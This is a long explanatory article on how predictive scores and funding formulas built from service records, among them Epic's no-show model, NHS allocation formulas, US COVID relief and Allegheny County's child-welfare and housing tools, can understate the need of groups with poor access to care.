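One of the most widely available models for predicting missed appointments comes with Epic Systems' electronic health records. In 2020 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, warned that using it to overbook could harm patients when both people booked for a slot arrive, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*. Flagel's summary of the case lists ethnicity, religion and financial class among the model's inputs at the time. The university's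 health system rejected overbooking as inequitable and tried outreach instead. No-shows across 12 clinics fell by an average of 9% from the previous year, but there was no control group.

The model's accuracy may also be modest. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (2025), Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues tested the model's first version on 92,457 adults at 12 community clinics in north Texas, where 23% of appointments were no-shows. The AUC was 0.58, which means that a randomly chosen patient who missed an appointment had a 58% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing would give 50%.

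The predicted number of no-shows was 99% of the true number, but individual predictions were too extreme, with high scores too high and low scores too low. Agovi and colleagues found a calibration slope of 0.41, when it should be 1. If a score of 23% is correct, a patient with a score of 50% really has about a one-in-three chance of missing the appointment. An optimiser that paired two such patients would calculate a 25% chance of both coming, when the true chance would be about 45%.

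Calibration also differed by race. The model predicted 14% fewer no-shows than occurred among Black patients, 5% more among white patients and 1% more among Hispanic patients. For a mixed category that included Asian and Native American patients, and people with no recorded race, it predicted 27% more. The effect of these errors depends on how the clinic uses the score. Underestimating Black patients' absences would spare some of them a shared slot if the clinic overbooks, but some would miss a phone call if the clinic does outreach. An auditor cannot determine which of these will happen by comparing scores with recorded absences.

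Agovi and colleagues found that using the score to choose whom to contact for outreach was modestly better than contacting everyone or no one, but only at some cut-offs between 20% and 30%.

### Does calling people help?

Trials of outreach have had more encouraging results than trials of overbooking. Oikonomidi and colleagues found eight controlled trials, seven of them randomised, that used a predictive model to pick patients.

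| Action for patients with high scores | Trials | Change in no-shows |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 3 | 39% lower (median) |
| Text message | 1 | 9% lower (median) |
| Patient navigator, a trained person who helps to arrange care | 1 | 45% lower |
| Overbooking | 3 | uncertain |

Fewer no-shows do not always mean that more patients see a doctor. One of the phone trials suggests that calls probably do not increase attendance, presumably because some people who would have missed their appointments cancel or rebook instead. A cancellation frees the slot for the clinic, but the patient still goes without care unless they rebook. The review also found no trial that compared calling high-risk patients with calling everyone, so the score may add little beyond saving staff time.

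Few trials report effects by ethnicity or income. The text-message trial found no difference by race or by how much patients had to pay. The clearest result comes from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland that treats many patients on low incomes. Its staff phoned a randomly chosen half of the patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was 15% or more. Flagel reports no-show rates of 33% with the extra calls and 36% without them. Among Black patients the rates were 36% and 42%, so the calls helped them more than average and narrowed the racial gap. Case Western Reserve University announced a 36% reduction for Black patients, apparently mistaking their no-show rate for the change in it. The reduction was six percentage points, or about 14%.

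The callers at MetroHealth offered transport or a telehealth appointment to patients who mentioned a barrier. The lead researcher, Yasir Tarabichi, told Ideastream Public Media (2023) that minority patients were more likely to answer the phone. The trial cannot separate the effect of the offers from that of the reminder.

A plain reminder does not reliably reduce missed appointments. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned high-risk patients at a Zurich hospital to receive a call before an MRI scan or no call. The no-show rates were 21.9% and 22.0%. Only 58% of those called answered the phone. They missed fewer scans than those who did not answer, but people who pick up may be more likely to attend anyway. By contrast, *Predicting no-show appointments in a pediatric hospital in Chile using machine learning* reports that reminder calls cut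 no-shows by 10.3 percentage points. An offer of transport may likewise matter a great deal in some places and hardly at all in others.

Several NHS hospital trusts have also piloted no-show models, but few have published results. Laverty and colleagues followed a pilot in 2024 at a large English trust, which had bought a "Risk of Patient No-Show" model from an American supplier. The name suggests it is Epic's. The supplier had removed sex, ethnicity and other protected characteristics from the inputs after concerns about bias. Clerical staff were supposed to phone patients, starting with those at highest risk, and offer help such as transport or an interpreter.

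No-shows fell significantly in three of the nine services in the first phase, all of which were running other schemes to improve attendance. In the second phase they fell significantly in one of four services, from 20.4% to 19.1%. One service had comparable figures for each risk band, and no-shows there fell significantly only among medium-risk patients. The evaluation gives no results by ethnicity or deprivation.

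Its observations of staff do show how outreach can reproduce the barriers it is meant to remove. Most staff did not use the script offering help, and some calls lasted 20 seconds. When one patient asked for transport, a manager said the patient would have to arrange it. Some staff openly avoided calling patients who did not speak English as a first language, and others appeared to skip names that were not obviously British. A fair score would not have helped patients whom staff did not call. The trust later improved its training and kept the model, but let each service decide whether to use it.

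### An agent that chooses the double bookings

In most predictive overbooking, people write the objective and an optimiser finds a schedule for a known list of patients. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Amalina and An, 2026) proposes software that learns a booking policy instead. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Each time a patient asks for an appointment, this agent gives them their own slot, adds them to a slot someone else already has, or rejects the request. It decides using the patient's predicted chance of a no-show and the state of the calendar over 14 days.

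The agent has three objectives: to keep slots in effective use, to avoid having both patients in a slot turn up, and to bring the expected attendance in each slot close to one person. Amalina and An train several policies, each weighting the objectives differently, so that a clinic can choose one.

None of the three reflects who waits or for how long. Amalina and An model events only up to the time of the appointment and explicitly exclude waiting times. Avoiding double arrivals should reduce waiting overall, but the penalty for a double arrival is the same whichever patients it affects.

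The third objective also steers the agent towards double-booking the patients who are least likely to attend. In the five-patient example, d has a 60% chance of coming, so a slot with d alone is 0.4 short of one expected patient. Adding e brings it to 1.2, which is closer to one. A slot with a alone is at 0.9, and adding b would move it further from one, to 1.8. An agent that optimised only this objective would double-book d and e and give a and b their own slots, as the older optimiser did.

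Samorani and colleagues nearly eliminated the racial gap by changing how the objective counted waiting. Amalina and An's agent has no waiting term, so a clinic would have to extend the model to cover what happens after patients arrive before it could apply the same fix.

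## Past hospital use and revenue in public funding formulas

The problem with care-management and no-show scores, which rank individual patients, also arises when governments divide health money between areas. NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) describes how statisticians in England estimate need from past use of services, then try to remove the part of that use that reflects access. England has worked on the problem since the 1970s, and its formulas correct for much that the care-management score did not. They can still undercount people who are ill and do not get care.

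### Death rates in place of past budgets

When the NHS began in 1948, it took over hospitals that charities and councils had built, often outside the areas with the most illness. Each area's budget was then based largely on what it had spent the year before. Areas with few hospitals treated fewer patients and spent less, so they appeared to need less.

By the mid-1970s the health minister, David Owen, wanted a fairer method. In the Socialist Health Association's *Information And the Resource Allocation Working Party* (2013), a researcher recalls that one proposal was to allocate money to health authorities at random, which Owen found interesting but politically impossible. Random allocation could have shown how extra money changes the use of care, much as the Oregon lottery did for insurance. Owen set up the Resource Allocation Working Party (RAWP), which reported in 1976.

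RAWP wanted to reduce regional gaps in "the opportunity for access to health care of people at equal risk". It recommended allocating money by population, adjusted for age, sex and the standardised mortality ratio. This ratio is the number of deaths in an area divided by the number expected if its residents died at the national rates for their age and sex. If need rises in proportion to this ratio, an area of one million people with 10% more deaths than expected counts as 1.1 million people.

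Death registers include people who never reached a hospital, so RAWP's measure of need depended much less on where the hospitals were. The results showed that regions in the south of England were receiving more than their fair share, and money gradually moved towards the poorer and sicker north.

Death rates are a rough guide to need, though. Arthritis and depression create a lot of work for the NHS but cause few deaths directly. Death rates also don't show how much extra hospital care an area with 10% more deaths needs. To find out, analysts in the 1980s went back to data on use, so they had to account for how supply affects use.

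### Taking supply out of use

Gravelle, Sutton and colleagues (2003), in *Modelling supply and demand influences on the use of health care*, state the two assumptions behind this approach: demand and supply determine how much care people use, and need is an important part of demand. The simplest version is a regression across small areas:

use = a + b × need + c × supply + error

Use is hospital spending per head. Need stands for measures such as illness and death rates, and supply for measures such as hospital beds and travel time. The error is the part of use that these measures do not explain. The regression finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the data. The government then calculates a target for each area from its own need, but gives every area the same supply:

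target = a + b × need + c × average supply

Suppose that a is zero, each unit of need adds £200 per person, and each hospital bed per 1,000 people adds £100 per person. Areas P and Q have equal populations, and the average supply is four beds per 1,000 people.

| | Area P | Area Q |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 5 | 6 |
| Beds per 1,000 people | 6 | 2 |
| Past use per head | £1,600 | £1,400 |
| Target per head | £1,400 | £1,600 |

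P has used more care than Q because it has three times as many beds. Sharing money by past use would give P 53% of the total, but the formula gives 53% to Q, where people are sicker.

The effect of supply is hard to estimate because supply also responds to use:

supply = d + f × use + g × other influences + error

If people in P have an illness that the data do not record, they will use more care, and managers will add beds as the wards fill. An ordinary regression then attributes to the beds some of the use that the illness caused. Suppose it estimates the effect of one extra bed per 1,000 people at £100 a head when the true effect is £50. P has two more beds per 1,000 people than average, so the formula subtracts £200 a head from P's past use, although the extra beds caused only £100 of that and the other £100 came from need.

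Roy Carr-Hill and colleagues at the University of York addressed this problem in 1994 with two-stage least squares. The method predicts each area's supply from variables other than its use, then replaces actual supply with the prediction in the use equation. Beds that managers built in response to unrecorded illness should then no longer distort the estimate. This works only if the variables that predict supply have no hidden effect of their own on use, which is hard to check. Other ways to separate need from access rely on different assumptions.

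The current formula for general hospital care also adjusts for supply, but uses data on individuals. NHS England modelled the cost of each person registered with a GP in 2018/19 from their age, ethnic group, household, neighbourhood and diagnoses from hospital admissions in the previous two years. The supply variables it tested include travel time to hospitals, waiting times, beds and GP staffing. When it calculates targets, it sets supply to the national average, so that residents' distance from hospitals does not reduce an area's funding. One person's use hardly affects the number of beds, which weakens the feedback from use to supply, but an illness missing from the data could still affect both use and supply.

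Integrated care boards, the regional bodies that buy care, can also receive more or less than their target funding. NHS England moves them towards their targets by at most half a percentage point a year, so a board 5% below its target would take about four years to come within 3% of it.

No regression can determine which variables count as need, so the Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation, an independent group of academics, GPs and managers that recommends the formulas, has to decide. It left rurality out of its model of GP workload because it could not tell whether rural practices had more work or worked differently. Critics think the formulas neglect rural areas. *The rural penalty* (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, October 2026) summarised a report by the think tank Policy Exchange, which found that a fifth of England risks lower NHS funding and less access to doctors. Part of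 this complaint concerns the cost of providing care over long distances, which NHS England handles separately from need. For example, it adds £106 million for eight small, remote hospitals.

### Groups that use less care than their illness implies

Setting supply to the average corrects for a shortage of hospitals, but not for language barriers, mistrust or lack of time off work, which can keep people away from even a nearby hospital. If a group uses less care than equally ill people outside it, belonging to the group is associated with lower use in the regression. A formula that counts group membership as a need variable then gives the group a negative weight.

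Add such a term to the earlier example:

use = £200 × illness + £100 × supply − £150 × minority share of population

Two areas might both have an illness level of 6 and average supply, but with half the residents of the first belonging to the minority group and a tenth of the second. The formula would give the first area £1,525 a head and the second £1,585. The first would get £60 a head less because many of its residents already receive too little care, and the smaller budget would make it harder to reach them.

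Gravelle and colleagues found this pattern in English data. After they allowed for waiting times, distance, capacity and private health care, use rose as expected with death rates, self-reported illness, low education and low income. They also found horizontal inequity, meaning unequal care for people with equal need, by ethnicity and employment. Some of their illness measures came from a survey of individuals, which helped them detect this inequity because a survey can record illness in people who have never been to hospital.

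In *Inequity and inequality in the use of health care in England*, Morris, Sutton and Gravelle describe earlier studies in which GP consultations and inpatient care favoured poorer people, while outpatient visits favoured richer ones. Those studies considered only a limited range of health and supply variables, but they suggest that an analyst who checked inpatient care alone could miss a shortfall in outpatient care among poorer people.

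Dropping a variable with a negative weight from the regression can distort the other estimates. If the minority group is sicker than average, its low use will then make illness appear to require less care than it does, and every area with a lot of illness will lose money. It is better to keep the variable in the regression, where it absorbs the effect of poor access, and neutralise it when calculating payments. Gravelle and colleagues suggested a way to reduce the effect on the formula of the inequities they found. NHS England's mental health formula fixes "counterintuitive" variables at the English average, as it does with supply. In the example, that would give both areas the same amount.

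NHS England tested 16 ethnic groups, and its models estimated lower need for some of them than for White British people. It had no other evidence that these groups needed less care, so it interpreted the difference as unmet need and used the White British value as a floor. This is a sensible repair, but it treats White British people's access as the standard and does nothing for a poor white area where people also go without care. For general hospital care, NHS England could identify the ethnic group of only 61% of individuals and used neighbourhood figures for the rest. Among women who had given birth, and so had been in contact with health services, it could identify the ethnic group of 95%. This suggests that the people whose ethnicity is missing are probably those who use the NHS least.

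Some unmet need produces no negative weight for an analyst to correct. The models rely heavily on diagnoses from hospital admissions, and a person has to be admitted to receive one. Leaving supply aside, suppose a group gets 20% less care than equally ill people outside it, and also 20% fewer diagnoses. If each unit of illness requires £200 of care, a member with an illness level of 6 should get £1,200 of care but gets £960, and has a recorded illness level of 4.8. Because £200 × 4.8 = £960, the regression fits perfectly and group membership seems to make no difference. The formula therefore pays £240 too little for this person.

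NHS England recognises that diagnoses can reflect access. It tested a variable that counted how often a person had received the same diagnosis, and capped the count at three to keep out the effects of access. Neither the cap nor setting supply to the average helps someone whose illness was never diagnosed, because the missing diagnoses still lower the estimate of need.

### The adjustment for unmet need

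The advisory committee therefore adds a measure from outside the service records. For core services, which include most hospital, mental health and community care, the calculation before adjustments for local costs is roughly

share of money = 89.8% × share of modelled need + 10.2% × share weighted by avoidable deaths

Avoidable deaths are those that public health measures or timely treatment could have prevented. NHS England measures them in small areas and gives the worst areas disproportionately high weights. Suppose a board has 2% of England's modelled need but 3% of the population weighted by avoidable deaths. If avoidable deaths count for about 10% of the formula, the board's share rises to about 2.1%, or 5% more money. The increase would be 7.5% for GP services, where avoidable deaths count for 15%, and 2.5% for specialised services, where they count for 5%.

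RAWP used death rates to measure illness directly. NHS England now uses them to correct the models that replaced RAWP's method, but nobody has worked out how large the correction should be. The advisory committee says it cannot make an evidence-based recommendation, and NHS England has left the percentages unchanged for 2026/27. NHS England gives GP services the highest percentage because it expects them to deal with unmet need more effectively than hospitals can. That is a reasonable way to decide where money would do most good, but it does not estimate how much need the records miss.

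The adjustment must also serve NHS England's legal duty to consider health inequalities, so no one can say how much of the 10.2% is for unmet need. NHS England lists how to account specifically for unmet need as an unsolved problem, and acknowledges that a measure based on deaths may miss inequalities related to mental illness and learning disabilities.

According to NHS England's *Response to feedback on the specialised services allocation methodology*, the model implied that regions with deprived communities had been using more than their fair share of specialised services. Analysis of spending showed that the excess was not generally concentrated in the deprived communities, so NHS England concluded that moving towards the target allocations would not necessarily reduce care for those communities. But it also accepted some evidence that the model does not fully reflect the burden of disadvantage,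 and gave this as part of the case for the 5% adjustment. If the model misses need in these regions, some of their apparent excess use may reflect that need.

The formulas start from GP lists, which leave out people who are not registered with a GP. Studies of Gypsies, Roma and Travellers have found registration rates from 50% to 91%. The advisory committee considered a separate adjustment for homeless and Traveller populations, but found that the data were poor and that the adjustment would not materially change any board's share. The groups are small, so the committee may well be right about the shares. But even with a correct regional budget, unregistered people may still lack a doctor, because local boards and hospitals decide how to spend the money.

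### The payment formula for GP practices

The older Carr-Hill formula accounted for around three-fifths of payments to GP practices in 2024/25, according to the Health Foundation's *General practice funding in England*. Policy@Manchester (2026) explains that the formula's workload weights come from 2004 data on patients at under 5% of practices. Workload meant appointment time, and the weights depend only on a patient's age and gender, whether they had recently joined the practice, and whether staff had to visit them at home or in a nursing home.

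Appointment time, another record of use, can make patients seem to create less work when their practice has too few doctors to give them enough time. In 2016 the NHS updated the formula that divides GP funding between areas. The new model used the number of minutes staff had patients' electronic files open and took account of deprivation. It treated differences between individual practices as effects of supply and removed them. The formula for paying practices did not change, so the NHS can fund an area using one estimate of need and its practices using another.

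In October 2025 the government began a review of the Carr-Hill formula. It gave the National Institute for Health and Care Research six months to identify a new formula and assess whether it would be feasible, according to the announcement, *Patients in poorer areas to get better access to GPs*. Pulse's *Further details of GP funding review remit revealed* reports that the institute could depart from the existing approach, for example by using patient records. Better records of illness would measure need better than age and gender do, but they would leave out illness that has not been diagnosed.

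Pulse's *Carr-Hill GP formula should be updated to reflect morbidity and deprivation* reports a study proposing new workload weights, calculated from illness and deprivation and adjusted for practice capacity and unmet need. With an 11.6% rise in workload payments, these weights would give practices £99.75 per patient in the least deprived tenth and £108.18 in the most deprived, about 8% more.

In a written answer to Parliament on 23 March, the health minister Kinnock (2026, *NHS*) said he expected the first phase of the review to finish that month. Ministers would then decide whether to commission detailed modelling, and would consult the GP committee of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, before changing any payments. The institute does not appear to have published its findings by late 2026. The committee entered a formal dispute with the government in April over an imposed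 contract, and returned to negotiations in September. Pye (2026), in *Extra £50 per patient would 'regain' ground lost to inflation*, reports that the committee wants £50 more per patient. Without extra money, a new formula can raise payments to some practices only by cutting payments to others.

### Relief money that followed revenue

The United States made no comparable attempt to remove the effect of access when it began sending relief money to hospitals in 2020. Congress provided $100 billion in March and later raised the total to $178 billion, as *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* describes. The law designated the money for health care expenses or lost revenue due to the coronavirus and left the health department broad discretion over how to divide it.

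The department distributed an initial $50 billion based on providers' past revenue. According to Avalere Health's *COVID-19 Relief Funding for Healthcare Providers*, it first distributed $30 billion by each provider's share of certain Medicare payments in 2019. It then distributed another $20 billion to align the total with each provider's share of patient revenue in 2018.

Revenue depends on access in two ways, because it reflects both how much care people receive and how much their insurers pay for it. The two districts in the first worked example have equal need, but people in the first receive 90% of the care they need and people in the second receive 60%. If insurers in the first district also pay 20% more for the same treatment, its hospitals earn 80% more revenue and receive 80% more relief than those in the second. *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and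 Profits* (Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein, 2022) found that the tenth of hospitals with the highest share of Black patients had lower revenues and profits than all other hospitals.

Pragya Kakani and Amitabh Chandra, working with Mullainathan and Obermeyer from the care-management audit, examined what this meant for counties. The counties with the highest proportions of Black residents received $506 per resident, a third more than the $380 other counties received, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). But when the team compared counties with the same funding, the disproportionately Black counties had significantly more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial condition. The gaps were widest among counties with a lot of relief money per person, according to a summary by NBER (2020), an economics research organisation. In BloombergQuint's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw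 Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*, Kakani objected that communities should not have to be sicker than others to receive the same amount.

The same article attributes part of the extra money to separate grants for hard-hit areas, the first of which sent $12 billion to 395 hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *COVID-19 relief fund distribution fell short for hospitals treating Hispanic, underinsured* reports that researchers found hospitals treating a large share of Black residents would have received substantially less than others without such grants. Paying by the number of COVID-19 patients thus offset some of the error from paying by revenue.

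Later studies had mixed results. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021) found that, among 2,709 hospitals, those in communities with a very high share of Black residents received meaningfully more funding. *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US* (Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021) found that hospitals with many COVID-19 cases received more from the grants for hard-hit areas, but so did academic hospitals that had more assets before the pandemic. Neither result contradicts the county comparison, since a community can receive more money than others and still too little for its need.

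Past revenue was a reasonable proxy if the target was lost income, because hospitals had cancelled much of their planned care and those that used to earn more had more income to lose. The department also needed a figure it could obtain quickly. But a given loss is more dangerous to a hospital with little money in reserve, and in the county comparison, hospitals in disproportionately Black counties had weaker finances than hospitals in other counties with the same level of relief. Kakani and colleagues concluded that the formula should follow measures of need more closely.

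In ordinary years, American hospital funding also depends on use. Medicare and Medicaid pay hospitals $24 billion a year to subsidise care for people on low incomes, largely according to how much care those people use, measured for example by the share of inpatients on Medicaid. Schpero and Chatterjee (2022), in *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments*, suspected the same fault here, because a measure based on inpatients does not count poor people near the hospital who need a bed and never get one.

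## County service records used to score families and homeless people

In the health cases, people with poor access left too few records, so scores and formulas underestimated their need. Records can also make a family look riskier than it is. Government databases include a family's use of public clinics and benefits but not its visits to a private therapist. If an agency treats more records as a sign of danger, a family that relies on public services will look riskier than one that pays for private care, even when both have the same problems.

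Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, links its records of child welfare, courts, jail, publicly funded health care, benefits and homeless services in a single Data Warehouse. It uses them to produce two scores. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) helps staff decide whether to investigate a family, so a high score can lead to an unwelcome visit. The Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) helps them decide which homeless people to house first, so a high score is an advantage. A score lowered by missing records can therefore spare a family an investigation or keep a homeless person from getting housing.

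### A call about a child

State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse. County staff use the AFST when deciding whether to investigate other reports, which mostly allege neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the process. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

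A call screener reads the allegations, looks up the family's history and then runs the tool. For each child in the home, the tool estimates the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates, and converts that estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. The inputs include earlier reports to child protection, contact with the courts, jail and other county systems, and the child's birth record, but not race. They cover parents, other household members and alleged perpetrators.

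If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice without the score, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the screener sees a low-risk notice recommending against investigation but can overrule it without approval. In all other cases, the screener sees the score and no recommendation. Investigators never see the score.

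The first version, which the county introduced in August 2016, also used receipt of public assistance as an input. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the second version dropped this input in late 2018 and added birth records.

### How unequal records distort a score

Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, analyse what happens when a database records an input more completely for one group than for another. Government databases usually list health care paid for by Medicaid but not care paid for by private insurers. Nothing marks the gap, so a parent who had no treatment and a parent who had private treatment both appear as a zero. In simplified notation,

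recorded value = true value × ξ

where ξ is 1 if the database captures the care and 0 if it does not, and the chance of a 1 differs between groups.

Suppose that half of all families have public insurance and half have private insurance. In each group, half of the parents have had four episodes of mental health treatment and the rest have had none. Suppose also that a family's true risk is 2 plus the number of episodes, and that the database captures every public episode and no private ones. A model that learns from these records will make the following predictions:

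| Family | True risk | Recorded episodes | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance, treated | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Public insurance, untreated | 2 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Private insurance, treated | 6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Private insurance, untreated | 2 | 0 | 3.3 |

The model has the same data for the last three rows, so it predicts their average risk for each of them, (2 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 3.3. If the county investigates every family with a predicted risk above 5, it will investigate half of the publicly insured families and none of the privately insured ones, although the two groups are equally risky. Adding insurance type to the model's data would correct the average prediction for each group, because the model would then predict 4 for every privately insured family and 2 for untreated families with public insurance. But the same families would still be above the cut-off, because nothing in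 the database shows which privately insured families are at high risk.

When a model uses several inputs, the direction of the error is less certain. Akpinar and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the model puts less weight on the incomplete input and more on inputs that correlate with it. The group with missing records can then score above the cut-off too often, but this seems to be uncommon in practice.

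They also tested the effect on birth records from an unnamed American county. They built a model like the one Allegheny County uses to offer voluntary support to families with newborns. It predicted whether child protection would remove a baby within three years. When they set the behavioural health records of mothers without Medicaid to zero, the model selected families on Medicaid about 10% more often, at cut-offs that selected up to a tenth of all families. The full effect could be larger, because the original data already lacked much of the private care.

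The team tried leaving out the health records as a remedy, but this reversed the disparity between Medicaid and other families, and the model selected significantly more Black families at cut-offs below about 7%. Another correction estimates how often each group's records are missing and adjusts both the training and the predictions. It narrowed the gaps considerably on a criminal justice dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy, but the team has not yet tested it on a county's service records.

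### What counts as harm to a child

A model can learn to correct a flawed input if its label is sound, as the first worked example showed. The first version of the AFST used two models with different labels. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Screeners saw whichever score was higher, so a family could look dangerous just because people were likely to keep reporting it.

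Repeat calls are weak evidence of harm. Staff seem to trust anonymous callers less than others. In the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed, the county investigated about 31% of anonymous reports, compared with 44% of all reports where staff could choose whether to investigate. The second version of the tool predicted only removal. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services explains that the model for repeat calls "lacked face validity", since a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

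Removal is a better label because a court has to order it, but it is still a decision by the child protection system. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny County has a similar gap, the label overstates the risk to Black children. The label also depends on whether the county investigates a call, because a child is less likely to be removed if nobody does.

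The developers therefore needed evidence from outside the child protection system, so they used hospital injuries. The department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the methodology report for the second version, includes an external validation and a classification of these injuries. Injuries are a good second measure because a badly hurt child will usually reach a hospital whatever the county decided about the family. Counting all serious injuries is safer than counting only those that doctors attribute to abuse, because several studies suggest that doctors are more likely to suspect abuse when the child is Black.

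However, a score can pass this kind of test and still be distorted by unequal records. In the example above, the families with a predicted risk of 6 are at high risk, so their children would have more injuries than other children on average. The model would pass even though it misses every high-risk family with private insurance. To find the fault, the developers would have to compare injuries among publicly and privately insured children with the same score.

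### The ACLU analysis and the county's replies

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) published an analysis of the tool. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that the tool's design choices amount to policy decisions. According to Youth Today, the analysis found that a record of using county mental health or other behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score. Three points can raise a score from 15 to 18, at which the county investigates by default.

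The researchers also objected that such records never expire, and wrote that they cast "permanent suspicion" on families and offer them no recourse (HRDAG, 2023). The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations, lists "risk by association" and the lack of any way to amend past data among their criticisms. A parent who recovered after treatment could look more dangerous than one who never sought help, and parents who learn this have a reason to avoid public treatment.

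Allegheny County's spokesman did not respond to reporters' detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms or the status of a federal inquiry, and said that the county does not comment on legal matters. The Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page stresses that staff use the score alongside their own expertise. It also cites an independent ethical review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

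Rittenhouse and colleagues make a better argument for the tool. It uses only information that screeners can already look up, and before 2016 they had little guidance on how to weigh it. If the county abolished the score, screeners could still see the same records. This is a reasonable reply to people who want to scrap the tool, but it doesn't settle how long an old treatment record should count against a parent.

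### What screeners do with the score

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whose score was 15 or more. The county later told them that their dataset sometimes counted one child as several, and sent a corrected version. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with the corrected data.

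| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff who see the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool existed | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The first analysis had put the top two gaps at 20 and 9 points, so this finding held after the correction. The correction reversed another finding, that the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff at predicting the tool's own outcomes. In the new data staff were ahead by 2 points, and the team no longer draws any conclusion about which is more accurate.

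Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the score-only policy is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. This is true, but the high-risk default is partly such a policy, because a high enough score leads to an investigation unless a supervisor intervenes. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores that high.

Interviews suggest that staff narrowed the gap partly by discounting old records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), a blog post by the research team, quotes one worker as saying that a prison term ten years ago has "nothing to do with what's going on today". Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, had the same complaint about a similar tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick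 and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports. Caseworkers ignored middling scores, and when they disagreed with a score, they often said it relied too much on the past. A high score changed their decision only twice.

Screeners can also notice when a score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a technical fault in Allegheny County produced incorrect scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow those scores. The paper also raises the concern that relying on the tool could disadvantage people who had sought government help in the past.

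The evidence that the tool helped reduce racial gaps has grown stronger. The department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports smaller racial differences after the county introduced the tool and made related changes to policy and practice. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points. That drop is larger than the one in the table, perhaps because the study counts reports instead of children and covers more years.

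The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%. This result is more convincing than the one for investigations because it has a comparison group, abuse reports, which the county investigates whatever the score. Without such a group, other changes around 2016 could explain part of the improvement in investigations. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a different child protection tool, also found a smaller racial gap among low-risk children when staff could see the score, although only about 4% of the children in that system were Black.

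These results make it unlikely that the tool increased racial disparities compared with unaided staff. They are less informative about poor families who use public services, because a tool can narrow the gap between Black and white families and still give higher scores to families on Medicaid than to equally risky families with private insurance. As of late October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use.

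### From a questionnaire to a database

The county has far fewer homes than eligible applicants. In 2019 it assessed more than 2,000 homeless households for long-term housing, and about 800 places became available, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Until 2020 staff ranked applicants with the VI-SPDAT, a widely used questionnaire that asks about subjects such as self-harm, drug and alcohol use, and risky sexual behaviour.

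The questionnaire did not use service records, but someone who didn't trust a stranger enough to disclose an addiction could score lower than an equally vulnerable person who spoke freely. Studies have found racial bias in the scores, which the department cites as a reason why replacing the questionnaire made housing decisions fairer. Such bias could come from differences in willingness to disclose, or from questions that suit one group's experiences better than another's. In a November 2023 methodology report, the department also complained that nobody had validated the questionnaire locally, that it took a long time to complete, and that it left people on waiting lists with little chance of help.

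The AHA replaced it in August 2020. The AHA uses the Data Warehouse to predict several events in the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: a psychiatric admission, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits and, since a 2025 update, any shelter stay or contact with street outreach workers. The last makes up half of the final score, which runs from 1 to 10, and the others make up a sixth each. Staff offer vacancies to the people at the top of the list, but a county coordinator makes the final decision.

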